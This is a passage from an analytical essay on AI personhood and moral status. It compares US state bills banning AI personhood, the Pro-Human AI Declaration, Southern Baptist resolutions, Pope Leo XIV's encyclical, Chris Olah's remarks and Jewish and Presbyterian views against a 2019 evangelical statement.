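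Smith's position is compatible with Article 1, since the signatories do not reserve legal personhood for humans there. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which already includes companies, ships and municipalities. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses companies and trusts to argue that legal agency does not require consciousness.

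Article 3 is a bigger obstacle. People would be ceding accountability, which the signatories forbid, if a robot's legal responsibility replaced that of its owner or maker, but not if it only added something, such as a fund from which victims could claim. The European Parliament met a similar difficulty when it suggested in a resolution that robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the resolution.

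Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, starts from premises much like Smith's but is far more worried. Ehrett holds that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of their created nature. But law develops by analogy, and Ehrett thinks lawyers could build a plausible case for AI personhood on the rights courts already give business corporations. Even a limited status for AI might therefore be hard to contain.

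### State laws and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

American legislators have mostly gone the other way from Smith. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, in AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), count bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. They describe all four as bans, but the wording varies:

- Idaho's law of 2022 says that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood.
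- Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in a similar list. By June 2026 the Nonhuman Rights Project had challenged it on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).
- North Dakota's law of 2023 began as a ban that covered even corporations. Liebman notes that legislators removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person".
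- Tennessee's law of April 2026 is also a definition. FastDemocracy summarises it as clarifying that a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or any type of machine. An earlier version, which Legilist's *SB 837* describes, would also have defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*.

Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but got stuck in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than a ban on personhood, with a clause, quoted in the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, that declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state still had no substantial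 AI regulation. In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Some sponsors sound a lot like the signatories. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, answered "imago dei", Latin for "image of God". He also told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Tennessee's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life", in the words of the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, combined the themes of Articles 1 and 3. The Oklahoma House of Representatives'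 *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines must never be raised to the status of the people they serve, and that AI should not "replace human responsibility".

No source ties any of these laws or bills to the 2019 statement. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because American conservatives could have drawn the ideas of the image of God and a Creator who endows people with rights from many other sources. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all 12 states, finds that the early bills were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural objects, and that many share nearly identical text. North Dakota's sponsor had a different motive. He told Bloomberg Law, in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out Congress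 and the state legislatures.

The bans on AI personhood don't follow from the signatories' theology either. A company has no soul and will not face the last judgement, yet Tennessee's law still treats companies as legal persons. A legislator who wants to deny personhood to AI but keep it for companies needs a practical argument, and the usual one is that businesses would blame their software for the harm it does. That fear is reasonable and close to the concern behind Article 3. Alexander and Caviola reply that personhood might sometimes improve accountability, since an AI agent with its own assets would have something to lose by breaking the law, and it may be hard to prove that any particular human was at fault. They admit that personhood might also help companies avoid liability or help rogue systems gather wealth, and they want the question left open.

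Another problem with the Ohio bill is that a legislature cannot determine by vote whether a machine is sentient. Article 1 of the evangelical statement is more cautious because it leaves open whether machines could be conscious. But the signatories' denial of moral agency to any AI that will "ever be created" is as permanent as the bill's position. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, suggests that personhood bans should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, though such a clause is easier to include in a statute than in a statement of doctrine.

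The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a non-binding list of 33 principles, came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Like the state laws, it has no documented link to the 2019 statement. It is more exact than Article 3 about control, and calls for humans to decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and to have the authority and capacity to understand and override them. The official who rubber-stamps thousands of decisions would satisfy Article 3, at least on Bartlett's reading, but not this standard. A separate principle forbids using AI as a "liability shield".

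Under the declaration's principle on personhood, AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and developers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood." The second requirement would be pointless if no machine could ever deserve personhood. The signatories of the 2019 statement consider a machine with a claim to moral standing impossible, while the declaration treats it as something engineers might build but should not.

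## How churches have restated the claim since 2019

Southern Baptists have drawn on the 2019 statement, though nothing shows that the state legislators or the Pro-Human AI Declaration did. Southern Baptists have issued at least three later texts on AI, and the wording of the claim about humans and machines changes each time.

### The 2023 resolution

In June 2023, messengers at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The vote was overwhelming, according to The Christian Post (2023). Unlike the 2019 statement, the resolution was the denomination's own text on AI. Evan Lenow, the ERLC's new president in 2026, said in the Illinois Baptist (2026) that resolutions are technically nonbinding but represent what the messengers at a meeting believe and want to promote. Among churches that govern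 themselves, only the denomination's confession of faith would carry much more weight.

The messengers cited the 2019 statement by name and noted that "our own" ERLC had led it, so its influence is documented. But they quoted only its lines about the gospel and the church's role in proclaiming human dignity. They took nothing from Article 1 and did not repeat its rule against assigning dignity or moral agency to technology. They came closest in their preamble, which says that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God," bear the moral responsibility for developing and using AI. That claim is about who is responsible for the technology, which is the subject of Article 3.

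The messengers were clearer about human worth than the 2019 signatories. They complained that society's false assumptions about being human are often grounded in what people can do "rather than in divinely granted ontological status", meaning what a person is. This commits them to the view that dignity is a status God grants. Their expectation that AI would "surpass human ability in particular ways" helps explain the choice, since every such advance would threaten human worth if it depended on ability. The messengers did not try to show that God could not give a similar status to something else.

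The messengers also used the word "usurp" differently in 2023. Under Article 1, people must not use technology to usurp humanity's dominion. This is a warning, because humans can lose their dominion. The messengers confessed that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God." Since nobody can take God's sovereignty, the newer wording is a reassurance, and it is less help to anyone worried about handing decisions to machines.

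Brent Leatherwood, then the ERLC's president, said the resolution would become the cornerstone of the agency's advocacy on AI (McWhorter 2023, *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*). The agency's policy brief, *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity*, cites both the resolution and the 2019 statement and puts human dignity at the centre of any AI regulation. It names no bill, does not mention legal personhood, and is compatible with almost any AI bill.

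### Whether the resolution was the first

An ERLC spokesperson told McWhorter that the SBC had become the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on AI ethics. Leatherwood went further, calling the resolution the first of its kind "for any denomination or network of churches". The Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* more cautiously describes it as "believed to be the first". The Christian Post wrote that "it appears" to be the first, and added that the Vatican was reportedly preparing a statement.

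The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, developed the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) records that eleven world religions committed themselves to it at Hiroshima in July 2024.

The Southern Baptist claim to be first depends on whether a text from a church agency counts. If it does, the 2023 resolution was third at best, after the ERLC's own 2019 statement and then the Rome Call. If only a vote by a denomination's delegates counts, the Rome Call is excluded and there is a good case that the resolution was first, at least among national Protestant denominations. Nobody seems to have done the search needed to test the wider claim about any religious body anywhere.

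### Brentwood and Alabama

Lifeway, the SBC's publishing agency, released the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* in June 2026 as a guide for ministers. It had invited pastors, professors and representatives of every SBC entity to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, that April to help write the statement. The heads of the ERLC, the SBC's Executive Committee and all six Southern Baptist seminaries are thanked in the text for their "cooperation and support". The statement therefore has considerable institutional backing, but the messengers did not vote on it and, like the 2019 statement, it has no mandate from the churches.

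The link to 2019 is closest here. Thacker was the principal drafter, and the drafters name the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution as foundations. Some of the vocabulary also survives. The 2019 signatories called informed consent "requisite" but not sufficient, in a passage that Relevant quoted, and Swamidass objected to the word "requisite". The Brentwood drafters write that "consent is requisite" and that Christians should go beyond it. The rule is more reasonable here because the drafters are worried about a pastor pasting a church member's private troubles into a chatbot.

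The drafters write, "These tools are not moral subjects." The term is new and vaguer than "moral agent", because a moral subject might be a being that can do wrong or one that others can wrong. They add that AI tools cannot experience "God's saving message for humanity". The passage concerns missions and evangelism, and its main purpose is to stop churches from treating a chatbot as a missionary. Still, denying that machines can experience something comes nearer to a position on consciousness than anything in Article 1. The Brentwood drafters also use the present tense about "these tools", while the 2019 signatories denied moral agency to any AI that people will ever create.

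Their account of human dignity combines three readings of the image of God that theologians often treat as rivals: the image as a capacity, a relationship and a task. The drafters write that human value comes "from the simple fact that God loves us" and that the image shows itself in "our rational, relational, and representative capacities". Because they treat these capacities as expressions of the image and not as its basis, they avoid the usual objections to the capacity reading.

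Southern Baptists have also changed their minds somewhat about tools. In 2019 the signatories denied that the *use* of AI is morally neutral, and Thacker told the launch audience that the evil lies in human beings. By 2023 the messengers wrote that people design such tools "with distinct values and purposes in mind". *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), the ERLC's guide for churches, says that AI is not neutral, and the Brentwood drafters agree. This is an improvement, since a chatbot built to keep people talking affects a lonely user even if that user means no harm, but that doesn't make it a moral agent. The drafters trace a tool's values to its creators and the wider culture, so human beings remain responsible, as Article 3 requires, but the responsibility extends beyond the user.

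The most recent restatement is also the bluntest. Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention met in Trussville on November 17 and 18, 2026, and adopted a resolution on AI without changes (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). State conventions are separate from the SBC, so the vote represents only Alabama's messengers. The messengers affirmed that "no machine bears the image of God" (Yaffee, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, 2026) and that God gave each person a dignity, worth and moral responsibility "which no machine can possess or confer".

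The Alabama messengers say what machines cannot have, whereas Article 1 only states what people should not assign to them. The word "confer" is a useful addition because it means that a machine's rating of a person, for instance as a worker or a borrower, cannot determine that person's worth. The messengers also defined AI broadly enough to cover any machine-based system whose predictions or decisions influence the world, "by whatever name it may be called", which would include a spam filter. That breadth is harmless in a statement about dignity, since nobody thinks a spam filter has dignity, but it would make the definition clumsy in a law.

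The Alabama wording closely resembles Article 1, with dignity, worth, moral responsibility, dominion and stewardship all in a single sentence. Alabama Baptists probably borrowed from the 2019 statement, but this is undocumented. Yaffee quotes no reference to the statement, and they could have got the same ideas from the 2023 resolution or from Genesis.

### Pope Leo's reasons

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a letter of teaching addressed to the whole Church, on May 25, 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* is 42,000 words long, far longer than any of the Baptist texts. In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body and "do not feel joy or pain". He says they may simulate empathy but do not understand what they produce. He also denies that they have a moral conscience, arguing that they do not weigh right against wrong, grasp the ultimate meaning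 of a situation or "bear responsibility for consequences".

In paragraph 198 he criticises talk of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. He answers that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation". In 2019 the ERLC had loosely called self-driving cars "artificial moral agents".

Leo and the 2019 signatories reach similar conclusions from different premises. The signatories argue that only humans bear God's image and will face his judgement, while Leo argues from what machines lack. His reason for excluding machines therefore doesn't depend, as Article 1's does, on Genesis not mentioning them. His argument also rules out machines as moral patients, a question the signatories did not address, because it is hard to see how anyone could be cruel to a system that feels nothing.

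This argument is weak because it depends on claims about machines that could turn out to be wrong. Leo seems to know this, since he warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI "risks becoming quickly outdated" and that scientists do not yet understand these systems' internal representations. Yet in paragraph 233 he writes that "No computational system, however sophisticated," can create a conscience that discerns good from evil, which covers machines that nobody has built. Perhaps he means paragraph 99 as a description of current systems and paragraph 233 as theology. If so, the theological claim needs its own defence, and Cutter's argument about souls shows that believing in them is not enough. One of Leo's reasons is also circular. He treats machines' inability to bear responsibility as evidence that they lack a conscience, but whether they could bear responsibility is part of what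 people disagree about.

Leo's position overlaps with the Southern Baptist texts, but there is no sign that he or his advisers drew on them. Catholics have their own long tradition on human dignity.

### Olah's remarks and the replies

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. He leads a team that studies what happens inside the company's Claude models. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said he wanted the Church's help with three questions: sharing AI's gains with the global poor, helping people and families flourish, and the nature of the models themselves. On the third, he said that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including structures that mirror results from human neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction,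 fear, grief, and unease." He said he did not know what this meant but thought it "warrants ongoing discernment."

A state that "functionally" mirrors fear has some of the effects that fear has in a person, such as steering behaviour away from something, whether or not anybody feels it. Leo could therefore accept everything Olah reported, because he accepts that machines can imitate such states but denies that they experience them. But he offers no way to check that the experience is missing, and research like Olah's makes it harder to treat its absence as obvious.

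*Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, a blog post by a non-Catholic who works on AI welfare, reads Olah as gently criticising the encyclical's confidence. It argues that believers can be more open-minded than Leo, because Catholics need not agree with every sentence of an encyclical and paragraph 98 itself calls for research. That seems right, though a Catholic would normally give an encyclical more weight than a Baptist gives a resolution. The writer also claims that Catholic premises would still support taking AI welfare seriously, but admits to being an interested party.

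A Catholic reader replied under the post with more specific evidence, including a finding by Anthropic's researchers that 171 internal patterns for emotions influenced a model's behaviour. The reader still believed that only humans have souls of the relevant kind, but thought the question had to remain open. This position is probably closer to paragraph 98 than to paragraph 99.

Olah told his audience that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and other pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. Listeners could fairly apply that to his own remarks. But these pressures push in both directions, since a company might want the public to find its product mysterious but surely would not want people to think it suffers. The blog post treats his uncertainty as sincere, and nothing in the speech suggests otherwise.

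### Evangelicals and Jews in Rome

In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rome. The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the statement, according to EPPC (2025), a Washington think tank whose president signed. Walter Kim also signed; he is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents evangelicals across many denominations. His association mistakenly reported that participants had signed the Rome Call. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the new statement, which cites the Rome Call as an earlier document.

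The signatories affirm that all people, made "in the image and likeness of our Creator", have inherent dignity. They refuse to "idolize or worship AI", and they oppose building superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe and controllable and that the public wants it. They also write that "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." The word "remaining" implies that AI might become something other than a tool. This wording is closer to the Pro-Human AI Declaration than to Article 1, because it suggests that engineers could turn a tool into another kind of being. In the passages that Christian Daily quotes, the signatories do not deny that a machine could have dignity.

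Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition signed both this text and the 2019 statement. A shared signatory is stronger evidence of a connection than similar wording, but much weaker evidence than a shared drafter would be, and the source that the Rome signatories name is Catholic.

Kim gave his own reasons in The Wall Street Journal. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* starts from the same comparison with ancient kings as the task reading. He argues that Genesis "democratizes royal dignity" by extending it to everyone, including slaves. He uses this history to defend human equality against possible harm from AI, and does not discuss what a machine is worth. That question is not among his practical interests either. At a second summit in Athens in May 2026, the coalition launched a project called Moral Compass, whose work will include developing tools to measure whether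 AI systems fit ethical and religious values, according to the National Association of Evangelicals.

### A Jewish comparison

David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, interviewed Thacker about the 2019 statement for a podcast episode. According to the Times of Israel listing *AI and the Baptists*, they discussed what makes the statement particularly Baptist and how a Jewish one might differ. The listing also calls the document the SBC's official statement and the first from any religious denomination, repeating an error other writers made in 2019.

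Kalman would welcome a Jewish equivalent. He told J. Weekly that he wanted someone to "make a normative statement about how AI should and should not be used". One obstacle is that Judaism has no central leader. Southern Baptists also lack one, and their churches govern themselves, but in 2019 they had an agency whose job included writing such statements. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, identified the lack of a clear Jewish counterpart: "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this".

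Some Jewish thinkers express views much like those of the signatories. Kalman opposes AI-written sermons because, he says, people in religious communities need somewhere to be free of machines. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a Chabad-affiliated group for Jews in the technology industry, warns that people who ascribe emotions, consciousness and a soul to AI risk turning "a sophisticated instrument into an idol."

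Like Article 1, Lightstone warns about what people do to themselves when they assign too much to a machine. Thacker raised a similar worry in 2019 when he cited the golden calf. The danger is real for someone who treats a chatbot as all-knowing, but the warning is weaker as an argument about moral status, since thinking that a being has feelings is very different from worshipping it. People credit their dogs with emotions without any risk of idolatry. Lightstone's conclusion depends much more on his claim that AI is a tool and has no soul than on the warning about idolatry.

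### A more open Christian view

Christopher Benek, the Presbyterian pastor who criticised the 2019 statement over job losses, is willing to consider that AI could be redeemed, a possibility these texts exclude or ignore. An introduction to one of his keynotes, on a Mormon transhumanist website, praises him for asking whether AI "might itself be redeemed" and join in the work of redemption. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits. According to the introduction, Mormon transhumanists see creation, intelligence and transformation as inseparable.

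Benek's question puts him at odds with the Brentwood drafters, who say that AI cannot experience salvation or serve as a minister of reconciliation. It also challenges Article 3. In most Christian teaching, redemption is for beings that have sinned, and a being that can sin is accountable for its actions. If a machine could be redeemed in that sense, God would presumably judge it, and the signatories' argument that only humans face judgement would fail. Benek could avoid this conflict by using "redeemed" more broadly, as Paul does when he writes in Romans 8 that the whole creation will be set free from decay. That creation includes rivers and forests, which nobody holds morally responsible. In this broader sense, a machine could be redeemed without being a moral agent, which would be consistent with Article 3.
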